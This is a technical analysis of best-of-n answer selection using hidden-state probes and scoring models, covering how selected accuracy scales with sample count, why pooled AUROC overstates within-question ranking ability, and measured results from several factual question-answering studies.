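The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean matters most when n is small, but the σ term keeps growing and eventually determines whether the top-scoring response is correct. If correct responses have the higher mean score and incorrect ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero.

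The highest incorrect score typically catches up with the highest correct one at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This is extremely sensitive to the spreads. Let correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect scores mean 0. If the incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, although AUROC hardly differs (0.71 and 0.74). Accuracy can start to fall well before n*. With a standard deviation of 1.2, precision already declines for scores above 3.3, which fewer than 1% of responses reach.

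Even when accuracy tends to 1, it does so slowly. For pass@n, the shortfall on a single question shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed, the shortfall in selected accuracy shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

Under the normal model, accuracy levels off between 0 and 1 only if correct and incorrect responses have exactly the same score distribution, so Yano and colleagues expect plateaus to be very rare. This conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the normal curve. Suppose both distributions have exponential tails, so that the density of scores falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each extra unit, and the correct scores are the incorrect ones shifted up by one unit. At high scores, the density of the correct distribution is then always e times that of the incorrect one. With p = 0.40, precision and selected accuracy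 both settle at 0.64. A plateau requires only that the slope of the ROC curve at the origin be neither zero nor infinite.

Yano and colleagues found that real reward models gave correct responses higher mean scores, but that the scores of incorrect responses often had larger variances. If the tails were normal, accuracy would rise and then fall as more responses were sampled. Assuming normal tails is risky, however. Iyengar used six attempts per task to forecast selected accuracy at n = 16 on SWE-bench Verified, and the forecast was 2.4 points too high with the measured tails and 7.4 points too low with normal tails.

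### Questions with few possible answers

Smooth score distributions are a poor model of short factual answers. If a response contains only the answer, two identical responses have identical hidden states and therefore the same score. Each distinct answer is then its own bin, with a precision of either 0 or 1.

In the earlier example of the river that flows through Seville, suppose the model answers "Guadalquivir" 55% of the time, "Guadiana" 43% and "Ebro" 2%. The probe scores Ebro highest, then Guadalquivir, then Guadiana. The selected answer is right if no response is "Ebro" and at least one is "Guadalquivir", which has probability 0.98^n − 0.43^n. Accuracy rises from 0.55 for one sample to 0.89 for five, then drops to 0.82 for ten and 0.13 for 100.

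When n is large, the pool contains every answer the model can give, and probe selection always picks the one with the highest score, however rarely the model gives it. Majority voting instead converges on the most frequent answer, which here is the correct one. Over many questions, the accuracy of probe selection approaches the share of questions on which the highest-scoring of the model's possible answers is correct.

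An answer with probability q has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3/q samples, so an answer that the model gives 2% of the time needs about 150 samples. Lowering the temperature usually makes such answers rarer, so more samples are needed before they affect accuracy. The accuracy that the curve approaches does not change if the scores stay the same and every answer can still appear.

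Long responses can express the same answer in a huge number of ways, each with its own score. A single highest-scoring response still exists because the length is limited, but no practical number of samples would reliably include it. The formula with continuous scores is therefore the better guide for worked solutions to mathematics problems.

### From one question to a benchmark

Accuracy on a benchmark is the average of P_n over its questions, so rising and falling curves can partly cancel out, as they did in the first Seville example. Researchers have to calculate the limit for each question before averaging. Pooling all responses and taking the precision of the highest scores gives a different number, because responses with the same score can be correct more often on easy questions than on hard ones. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), responses that a scoring model rated between 0.8 and 0.9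 were correct 98.3% of the time on the easiest third of questions, 93.4% on the middle group and 75.6% on the hardest, with difficulty judged by the scores of the competing responses. The highest scores in pooled data come mostly from easy questions, but the system has to answer the hard ones too. Iyengar's forecast for n = 16 was 5.3 points too high with pooled scores, and allowing each task its own average score reduced the error to 2.4 points.

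There is also a limit to how fast the curve for one question can change. Split 2n responses into two halves of n. The overall winner must be the winner of one of the halves, so it is correct if both half-winners are correct and wrong if both are wrong. Therefore

P_n² ≤ P_2n ≤ 1 − (1 − P_n)²

and doubling n changes accuracy by at most P_n(1 − P_n), a bound that Sarkar and Baichoo prove in a more general form. A question at 0.50 can move by as much as 25 points, but one at 0.95 by less than 5.

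This helps explain why benchmark curves flatten. Sarkar and Baichoo analysed 185 sets of scored responses and found that single-question curves can end anywhere from 0 to 1 while their average rises smoothly. At n = 64, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was right. For a benchmark accuracy of 60%, that makes the average of P_n(1 − P_n) about 0.06, so doubling n to 128 could change accuracy by at most six points. A benchmark curve can therefore flatten because accuracy on most questions has settled close to 0 or 1, even if precision is still changing within each question.

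### How safe the assumptions are

Independence holds when a system generates each response separately with the same prompt and settings. It fails if the model sees its earlier attempts or is told to try something different. Duplicate answers from separate draws are still independent, although Iyengar lists duplicates as a kind of dependence that the formula ignores. They violate the assumption of no ties, which the binned formula handles.

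Ties for the top score can severely limit how much selection improves accuracy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, a 2026 paper on scores for text summaries, describes cases in which 85–89% of 1,600 items shared the top score. If 87% of a model's responses to a question tied at the top, selecting from a large sample would mean choosing at random from that group. The group's precision could not exceed p/0.87, so with p = 0.40, selection accuracy would never exceed 0.46. Taking the first tied response is, on average, as accurate as choosing one at random, because the order of independent samples is unrelated to their correctness.

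To check their formula, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated selection. The two agreed closely, with errors below one percentage point on a question they discuss in detail. Because the predictions and simulations used the same responses, this agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the formula can forecast accuracy on new samples. Forecasting requires a good estimate of the highest scores. The top 1% largely determines accuracy at n = 100, but it contains only about ten of the 1,000 responses to a question.

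## Ranking answers to one question versus recognising easy questions

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be of little use for choosing among responses. Most papers report pooled AUROC, which is calculated over the responses to all questions together, so a probe can score well by recognising which questions the model usually gets right. Recognising easy questions doesn't help with selection, because all the candidates answer the same question.

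### The question term and the response term

Let h be the hidden state of one response, and let m be the average hidden state over all the responses the model might give to the same question. The probe's logit, which is its score before the sigmoid, is the sum of two terms:

w·h + b = (w·m + b) + w·(h − m)

The question term, w·m + b, is the same for every response to a question. It is high when the probe's scores for the model's responses to that question are high on average. The response term, w·(h − m), differs between responses and averages to zero across them.

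All n responses to one question have the same question term, so only the response term affects which one the probe selects. Adding the same constant to the logit of every response to one question changes neither the selected answer nor the within-question AUROC, but it can change the pooled AUROC a great deal.

Suppose a model gets half the questions in a benchmark right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A probe gives every response to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every response to a hard question a score of 0.1. A random correct response comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and a random incorrect one comes from a hard question 90% of the time. The correct response therefore scores higher in 81% of such pairs and ties in 18%. With ties counted as half, pooled AUROC is 0.90, and the probe is also perfectly calibrated. But all responses to the same question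 tie, so selected accuracy is 50% for every n.

Conversely, a probe could rank every correct response above every incorrect one to the same question, but add a large constant to all its scores on hard questions. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.19, far worse than chance, but it would still select a correct response whenever the model had sampled one.

Pairs of responses to the same question also contribute very little to pooled AUROC. Xi and colleagues tested a probe on ten responses to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. About 73% of the responses from one model, Qwen3-14B, were correct, which gives nearly 20 million pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. Only 266 questions had both correct and incorrect responses, and each gave at most 25 pairs. So at most 6,650 pairs, or 0.03% of the total, came from the same question, and ranking them all wrongly would hardly have changed the probe's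 pooled AUROC.

The question term is useful for other decisions, such as whether to answer or how many samples to draw for a question. It also affects filtering with a fixed threshold. If the question term is low enough, all responses to that question fall below the threshold, however well the probe ranks them.

### How well probes rank answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC for the same probe. They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and three other collections of short factual questions. Two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, gave ten responses per question at temperature 0.6. For each mixed question (one with both correct and incorrect responses), the researchers calculated how well three scores ranked the responses: the probe's score, the share of the ten responses that gave the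 same answer (answer frequency), and the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Dataset | Mixed questions | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question | Probe, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 266 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 | 0.948 |
| | EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.913 |
| | NQ-open | 361 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.826 |
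| | SimpleQA-Verified | 158 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 | 0.705 |
| | All four | 1,019 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 302 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 | 0.919 |
| | EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 | 0.902 |
| | NQ-open | 362 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.816 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 173 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 | 0.628 |
| | All four | 1,012 | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 | – |

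The probe's within-question AUROC is lower than its pooled AUROC everywhere, by 0.07 to 0.24, but still better than chance. For Qwen on all four datasets, the 95% confidence interval for within-question AUROC is 0.631 to 0.669, so the response term contains some information, but not much.

The formula for two samples gives only a small gain at an AUROC of 0.65. If the model gets a question right half the time, choosing the higher-scoring of two responses raises accuracy from 50% to 57.5%. With the TriviaQA AUROC of 0.743, accuracy rises to 62%. Qwen's ten responses included both right and wrong answers on 266 TriviaQA questions, and were all right or all wrong on the other 734. Even if Qwen answered each of the 266 mixed questions correctly half the time, a second sample would raise accuracy on the whole benchmark by only about three points.

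The figures for all four datasets weight every mixed question equally. Weighting each question by its number of correct–incorrect pairs would better reflect the effect on selection, because good ranking helps most when the model's answers are evenly split between correct and incorrect.

Answer frequency ranks the responses about as well as the probe does, slightly worse for Qwen and slightly better for Ministral. Majority voting selects the most frequent answer, which helps explain why Xi and colleagues found that probe selection and majority voting were almost equally accurate. The two methods may still choose different answers, because scores with the same AUROC can misrank different responses. If they do, combining them could be more accurate than using either alone.

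The same paper's results also give a rough estimate of how much each term contributes to the variation in probe scores. Xi and colleagues compared the average probe score over several responses with the model's true accuracy on the question. Averaging gradually removes the response term but leaves any error in the question term. For Qwen, the root-mean-square error fell only from 0.229 with one response to 0.187 with ten, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 among scores for the same question. The standard deviation of scores over the whole TriviaQA test set, also calculated from the paper's tables, was about 0.34. The response term would then account for about a sixth of the variance. Its share on the test set was probably smaller, because the 0.14 estimate comes from responses sampled at a temperature of 1.5, while the test set responses were sampled at 0.6.

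In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues made the question term nearly useless in another way. They asked two older models, Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, each TriviaQA question ten times, and for each model kept only the questions it got right about half the time. These questions were all about equally hard for the model, so recognising difficulty could help little. Their probe was the small neural network from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained it on questions from all but one of the quiz websites behind TriviaQA and tested it on questions from the remaining one.

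Averaged over websites, the probe labelled 56–59% of Llama's answers correctly, depending on the layer, and 56–58% of OPT's. Guessing would give about 50%. Choosing a better threshold made no significant difference. On sentences made from templates, such as the false claim that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34, the same kind of probe reached 83% accuracy for Llama.

If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread, 59% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. That is close to the within-question AUROCs for Qwen and Ministral, even though the models and the probe were different.

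### What training can change

Logistic regression uses whatever predicts correctness in its training data, and the question often predicts it better than the response does. Xi and colleagues trained their probe for Qwen on 9,987 responses to 10,000 questions, or about one per question, so the data contained almost no pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe's weak response term may therefore partly reflect how they trained it, not only what the hidden states contain.

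A simple remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses to each question, so that the question no longer predicts the label. Suppose that a correct and an incorrect response to one question have logits s₊ and s₋. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−s₊)) + log(1 + e^(s₋))

For a fixed difference between the logits, this loss is smallest when one is as far above zero as the other is below it. With logits of 1 and −1, the loss is 0.63. Increasing the question term by 2 changes the logits to 3 and 1 and raises the loss to 1.36. Fitting the probe therefore pushes the question term towards zero.

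A pairwise loss goes further and removes the question term from training altogether:

log(1 + exp(−w·(h₊ − h₋)))

Here h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states of the correct and the incorrect response. Both m and b cancel in the subtraction, so the loss is 0.13 whether the logits are 1 and −1 or 3 and 1. Pairwise training does not tie the score to a probability, so a score of 2 on one question need not mean the same as a score of 2 on another. This makes the score a poor guide to whether the system should answer at all. Pairwise training also uses only mixed questions, which were about a quarter of the TriviaQA test questions for Qwen.

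Yudin tested a pairwise probe in a Zenodo preprint. For each response, the probe combines the mean, standard deviation and final-token value of the hidden states at eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With four responses per TriviaQA question at temperature 0.3, probe selection was 56.4% accurate, compared with 51.3% for majority voting. An ordinary classifier could have a higher AUROC than the pairwise probe but select worse, because recognising easy questions raises AUROC without helping the classifier choose among responses to the same question.

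The reported share of the gap recovered, 58.4%, depends on the baseline. When at least one of the four responses was correct, the probe chose a correct one 91.2% of the time. This puts pass@4 at about 62%, and a share of 58.4% implies a baseline of about 49%. With majority voting as the baseline, the probe recovered slightly less than half the gap. On MATH, Yudin found a smaller advantage over majority voting of 2.1 points with two responses and a statistically insignificant 0.6 points with four.

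The choice of training questions also matters. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) trains its probe only on questions that the model knows, a method it calls knowledge-aware probing. If a model doesn't know an answer, a correct response may be a lucky guess, with a hidden state much like that of a wrong response. Such examples can teach a probe that the question is hard but little about how to tell the responses apart. Servedio and colleagues also trained on questions that the model at least partly knew, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but their probe was still weak.

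The wrong answers in the training data also need to resemble the ones the probe will have to reject. Kirin trained pairwise probes on candidate answers from public datasets, where many of the wrong coding and mathematics answers were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. The better probes ranked one of the best candidates first about 60% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. But their AUROC for identifying correct answers among the model's own samples was only 0.35 to 0.48. Although that test covered just 16 questions, the result fits the contrast Servedio and colleagues found between template sentences and model-generated answers.

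Pairwise scorers can also learn to favour an answer because of its position. An earlier scorer of Kirin's favoured whichever answer came first, and the tests always put the better answer first, which inflated the results. A probe of the form w·(h_A − h_B), with no added constant, avoids this because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score.

### Is the response term more than surface cues?

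Even a probe that ranks responses well may be detecting something visible in the text, such as length or formatting. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that linear probes learn superficial patterns of wording, not the structure of the reasoning. The source of the signal doesn't matter for accuracy on one benchmark, but a rule based on length may fail on a different task. If such a rule selects answers as well as the probe does, there is no need to read hidden states.

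Kirin tested this directly with a looped language model, which runs its layers several times for each token. The model answered each logic puzzle four times, and a probe applied to the complete responses chose one of the four. A second selector used only a response's length, a length ratio, whether it contained a final-answer line and whether it had reached the token limit. On 39 puzzles with both correct and incorrect responses, the probe chose a correct response 34 times and the second selector did so 35 times.

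Most of these groups offered an easy shortcut. In 34 of the 39, at least one response had no readable answer, often because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 groups, simply avoiding such responses guaranteed a correct choice. Kirin therefore built a second pool by sampling until each puzzle had four responses with readable answers:

| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups of four | 39 | 32 |
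| Correct choices expected at random | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Correct choices, probe | 34 | 27 |
| Correct choices, surface features only | 35 | 24 |
| Share of the gap recovered, probe | 69% | 56% |
| Share of the gap recovered, surface features only | 75% | 29% |

The shares are calculated from the counts, with single-sample accuracy as the baseline. They also hold for the full set of puzzles, because groups with four correct or four incorrect responses add nothing to the gap.

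The probe beat the surface features by only three choices out of 32 in the second pool. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from −6 to +25 percentage points. Establishing a nine-point advantage would take about 95 mixed groups, or around 330 puzzles if mixed groups occurred as often as they did here.

Another of Kirin's experiments shows that question difficulty can inflate a probe's AUROC and that a real response term can rest on a simple cue. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from responses that had not yet stated an answer. On a set of 1,164 puzzles, its pooled AUROC was 0.683. A baseline without hidden states, using token probabilities and six facts about the puzzle such as the length of its proof, reached 0.681. Those six facts cannot distinguish between two responses to the same puzzle, and on such pairs the baseline ranked only 52% correctly, compared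 with 74% for the probe. There were only 73 pairs, and the probe's 95% interval runs from 64% to 83%.

Ranking these responses early did not require access to hidden states. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. Much of the signal was related to timing. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe correctly ranked 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest. It seems to have detected mainly that the model was quickly reaching a wrong answer. That cue may not exist elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with chance.

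Comparisons that mix questions can make hidden states look more valuable than they are. Xi and colleagues also trained a classifier on response length, stated confidence, signs of hesitation and token probabilities. Its pooled AUROC for Qwen on TriviaQA was 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. The probe could owe this entire advantage to recognising hard questions better, so the result doesn't show that it is better at ranking answers to the same question.

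Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, set hidden states a harder test by asking how much they add to a strong combination of other information. Their baseline used the text of the question and the answer, formatting, token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They tested it on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The AUROCs for detecting errors were:

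| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states only | Both | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the recall task, hidden states did well alone but added almost nothing to the baseline, because it was already close to perfect. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions, though part of Llama's gain came from an incomplete baseline. Llama usually explains its choice, and its gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response as well as the selected option.

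All these AUROCs are pooled, and the multiple-choice task has only one scored response per question, so the gain there may come from recognising questions the model is likely to get wrong. That would not help a probe choose among several responses to the same question. The recall task has several responses per prompt, so comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt would directly test what hidden states add to the response term.

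## Measured curves in factual question answering

### Choosing among 30 answers

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues had four small language models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose one of the responses. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of short arithmetic word problems, and Winobias, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The researchers chose 30 responses because the share of trivia questions with at least one correct response levelled off at about that number.

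| Task | Model | Greedy | Random response | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Arithmetic | Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
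| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, probe selection beat greedy decoding by eight points and majority voting by four. For the base model, Mistral-7B, which has had no training in following instructions, it did slightly worse than either. But the probe was about equally good at choosing among each model's responses, beating a random response by eight points for the base model and seven for the instruct model. The results differ because a random response from the base model is nine points less accurate than its greedy response, and the probe's gain doesn't quite make up for this. The instruct model loses no accuracy by sampling. Pooled AUROC doesn't reflect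 this difference, since it was 0.84 for one model and 0.85 for the other.

The gains over a random response were often much larger on the other two tasks, up to 24 points in arithmetic and 25 on Winobias. Winobias is unusual because each sentence has only two plausible answers, so identifying the wrong one also identifies the right one. The probe may also have learned part of the task from its roughly 1,500 training sentences.

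### Where the gain comes from

Orgad and colleagues do not print pass@30, so the overall share of the gap recovered is unknown. Their breakdown by answer pattern partly makes up for this. In four of the patterns at least one of the 30 responses is correct by definition, which puts the ceiling at 100% and allows a calculation of the share. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Pattern in the 30 responses | Greedy | Random response | Majority vote | Probe | Share of the gap (single-sample baseline) |
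|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% | 35% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally common | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% | 60% |
| More than ten different answers, at least one right | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% | 46% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% | 45% |

The probe's advantage over majority voting comes from questions on which the model has no clear preference or prefers a wrong answer. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. No voting scheme could have done that. (The researchers chose this example to illustrate a success. On questions of this kind, the probe was right about half the time.)

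In the first row, where most of the responses are right, majority voting is almost always right, and the probe scores ten points lower because it sometimes overrules a correct majority. The base model shows both effects, but the balance is worse. Its probe found the right answer on only 27% of the questions with a dominant wrong answer, and on the mostly-right questions its accuracy was 91%, compared with 98% for greedy decoding.

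In arithmetic, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct rescued 82% of the questions with a dominant wrong answer, compared with 54% on Winobias.

### A thousand answers to each question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1. They used four types of question from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in the Wikidata database: whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions each. The models replied with just a name, and a larger model judged whether it matched the reference answer.

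To train the probe, they paired a correct greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 for each of 2,000 other questions.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
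| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Pass@1,000 | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |
| Share of the gap, greedy baseline | 15% | 16% | 4% | 11% |
| Share of the gap, single-sample baseline | 32% | 36% | 32% | 34% |

The last two rows follow from the printed accuracies. The probe recovers about a third of the gap for every model when the baseline is a random sample, but only about a tenth on average, and almost nothing for Gemma, when the baseline is greedy decoding.

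Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples is 10.4 points more accurate than picking a sample at random. A single greedy answer is already 7.9 points more accurate than a random sample, so the probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 points. This improvement was statistically significant for all three models. Majority voting, which needs no probe, gains 8.7 points over a random sample.

Gekhman and colleagues discarded about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct. These questions add nothing to the gap, so discarding them does not affect the shares.

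Errors by the judge probably make the ceiling look too high. The researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand, and their figures for questions about spouses imply that the judge accepted about 130 of roughly 311,000 wrong answers. That error rate is low, but it amounts to about one accepted wrong answer for every ten questions. The errors probably raise the ceiling by well under ten points, because some must fall on questions that also received a correct answer, and several may fall on the same question. The estimate is rough because it rests on six mistakes in 135 verdicts.

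### Correct answers that the model never gives

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, so no selector could have succeeded. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the probe would have selected the right answer if the model had produced it. They added the reference answer by hand whenever it was missing from the pool, then reran the selection. Average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%.

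This is not a usable method, because it requires knowing the answer. Its value is that it separates a failure to sample the right answer from a failure to select it. Combining the printed averages gives this division of the questions:

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The model gives a correct answer and the probe selects one | 23.7% |
| The model gives a correct answer but the probe selects a wrong one | 20.6% |
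| The model never gives a correct answer, but the probe ranks it first once added | 7.2% |
| The model never gives a correct answer, and the probe prefers a wrong one even when the right one is added | 48.5% |

The researchers counted a question toward the 7.2% in the third row only if no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples, the model's probability of generating the reference answer was below 1%, and the probe scored that answer above every wrong one. These questions account for most of the 8.3-point rise. The rest probably comes from questions on which the model had given a correct answer in other words and the probe scored the reference wording higher.

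With this probe, selection failures lowered accuracy almost three times as much as failures to sample a correct answer that the probe would have selected. The proportions vary by model. Adding the reference answer raised accuracy by 11.9 points for Mistral and 9.1 for Llama but only 3.9 for Gemma, whose probe often selected a wrong answer even when the right one was available.

Finding the missing answers would take many more samples, because new answers soon become very rare. On questions about authors, Mistral's last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

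Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know a fact perfectly, meaning that the probe scores correct answers above all plausible wrong ones, and still practically never state it. The probe ranked the reference answer first on about 13% of the questions that had no correct sample. Luck cannot explain this. Questions about spouses drew over 200 different answers on average, so a random ranking would put the reference answer first less than 0.5% of the time. Ranking by the model's own probabilities never put the reference answer first on the questions with no correct sample, as expected for answers too improbable to appear in 1,000 tries.

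It is harder to exclude the possibility that the probe partly learned to favour names written the way Wikidata writes them. In the training data, every correct answer matched the Wikidata wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a very high temperature. The added answers also always used Wikidata's wording, so such a preference would have helped them.

One of the paper's own examples suggests that wording matters. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe gave these scores:

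| Answer | Correct? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (added by hand) | yes | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.024 |

The probe selects a correct answer with or without the addition, even though a large majority of the sampled answers are BMW. But the scores of the two Volvo answers differ by a factor of almost six, although the judge accepted both. Part of the difference may be because "Volvo Buses" is more precise. Adding wrong names in the same Wikidata wording would show how much of the effect is due to the wording.

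### Curves up to 32 responses

Xi and colleagues measured selected accuracy at several values of n, and on more recent models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They sampled 32 responses per question and again used a probe trained only on TriviaQA. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the results were:

| n | Probe | Majority vote | Pass@n | Distance from probe to ceiling | Share of the gap (single-sample baseline) |
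|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 0 | – |
| 2 | about 75% | – | about 78% | 2.4 points | about 49% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 86.0% | 8.2 points | 37% |
| 32 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% | 10.1 points | 33% |

The shares are calculated values. For n = 2, the paper gives only the distance to the ceiling. The other figures in that row are approximations based on the probe's within-question AUROC of 0.743 and the two-sample formula, which gives the share on a single question as 2·AUROC − 1.

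Doubling the number of responses from 16 to 32 put a correct response into the pool on another 1.9% of questions, but selected accuracy did not change. Selection by the probe had achieved nearly all of its accuracy gain by n = 16. The share of the gap it closed fell because the ceiling, the percentage of questions with at least one correct response in the pool, kept rising.

TriviaQA was also the dataset on which the probe did best. At n = 32:

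| Model | Dataset | Single sample | Majority vote | Probe | Pass@32 | Share, probe | Share, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% | 33% | 28% |
| | EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% | 27% | 22% |
| | NQ-open | 44.0% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% | 7% | 20% |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% | 4% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% | 29% | 36% |
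| | EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% | 15% | 19% |
| | NQ-open | 37.0% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% | 14% | 13% |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% | 5% | 8% |

These shares are also calculated, and the single-sample accuracies come from a separate run with ten responses per question, so the small shares are sensitive to small errors in those accuracies. If Qwen's single-sample accuracy on NQ-open were off by one point in either direction, the probe's share would be 3% or 11% instead of 7%. On TriviaQA, the same error would give 28% or 37% instead of 33%.

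For both models, the datasets with a higher within-question AUROC had the same or a higher recovered share. Distance from the training data may partly explain the poor results on NQ-open, which consists of real search queries, and on SimpleQA-Verified. It cannot fully explain them, because EntityQuestions was also new to the probe, yet Qwen's recovered share there was 27%.

The choice of layer does not explain the low shares either. Across all 40 layers of Qwen, selected accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% on TriviaQA and between 43.1% and 47.1% on NQ-open.

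Majority voting did better than the probe in five of the eight comparisons, but most differences were about a point or less. The largest was 3.4 points, for Qwen on NQ-open. Anyone who can sample 32 responses to a short factual question can count the answers with little extra work, so on these results a probe adds little as a selector.

Weighting votes by confidence looks somewhat more promising. Xi and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to output the probe's score as its confidence. With 16 responses per TriviaQA question, accuracy was 77.8% when picking the most confident response, 78.6% with majority voting and 79.1% with confidence-weighted voting. Weighted voting's advantage over picking the most confident response was statistically significant, but its half-point advantage over majority voting was not. Pass@16 was 87.2%, so weighted voting, the best of the three methods, recovered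 only 35% of the gap.

### Why these results do not form one curve

Plotting the results at n = 30, 32 and 1,000 as a single curve would be misleading. Selected accuracy would fall from over 70% to 24%, but only because the 1,000-sample experiment used much harder questions, which the models rarely answered correctly even with greedy decoding. Plotting the share of the gap would be just as misleading, because the trend depends on the starting point. The share would appear almost constant from Qwen's 33% on TriviaQA at n = 32 to the 34% average at n = 1,000, but would appear to rise if the curve started from Qwen's 27% on EntityQuestions.

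Too much else differs between the experiments:

- Sampling. Gekhman and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Xi and colleagues used 0.6 and also restricted each step to the 20 most probable tokens, which keeps many rare answers out of the pool.
- Responses. The models in the 1,000-sample experiment replied with a bare name, while Qwen and Ministral wrote out their reasoning first, so the same answer could get many different scores.
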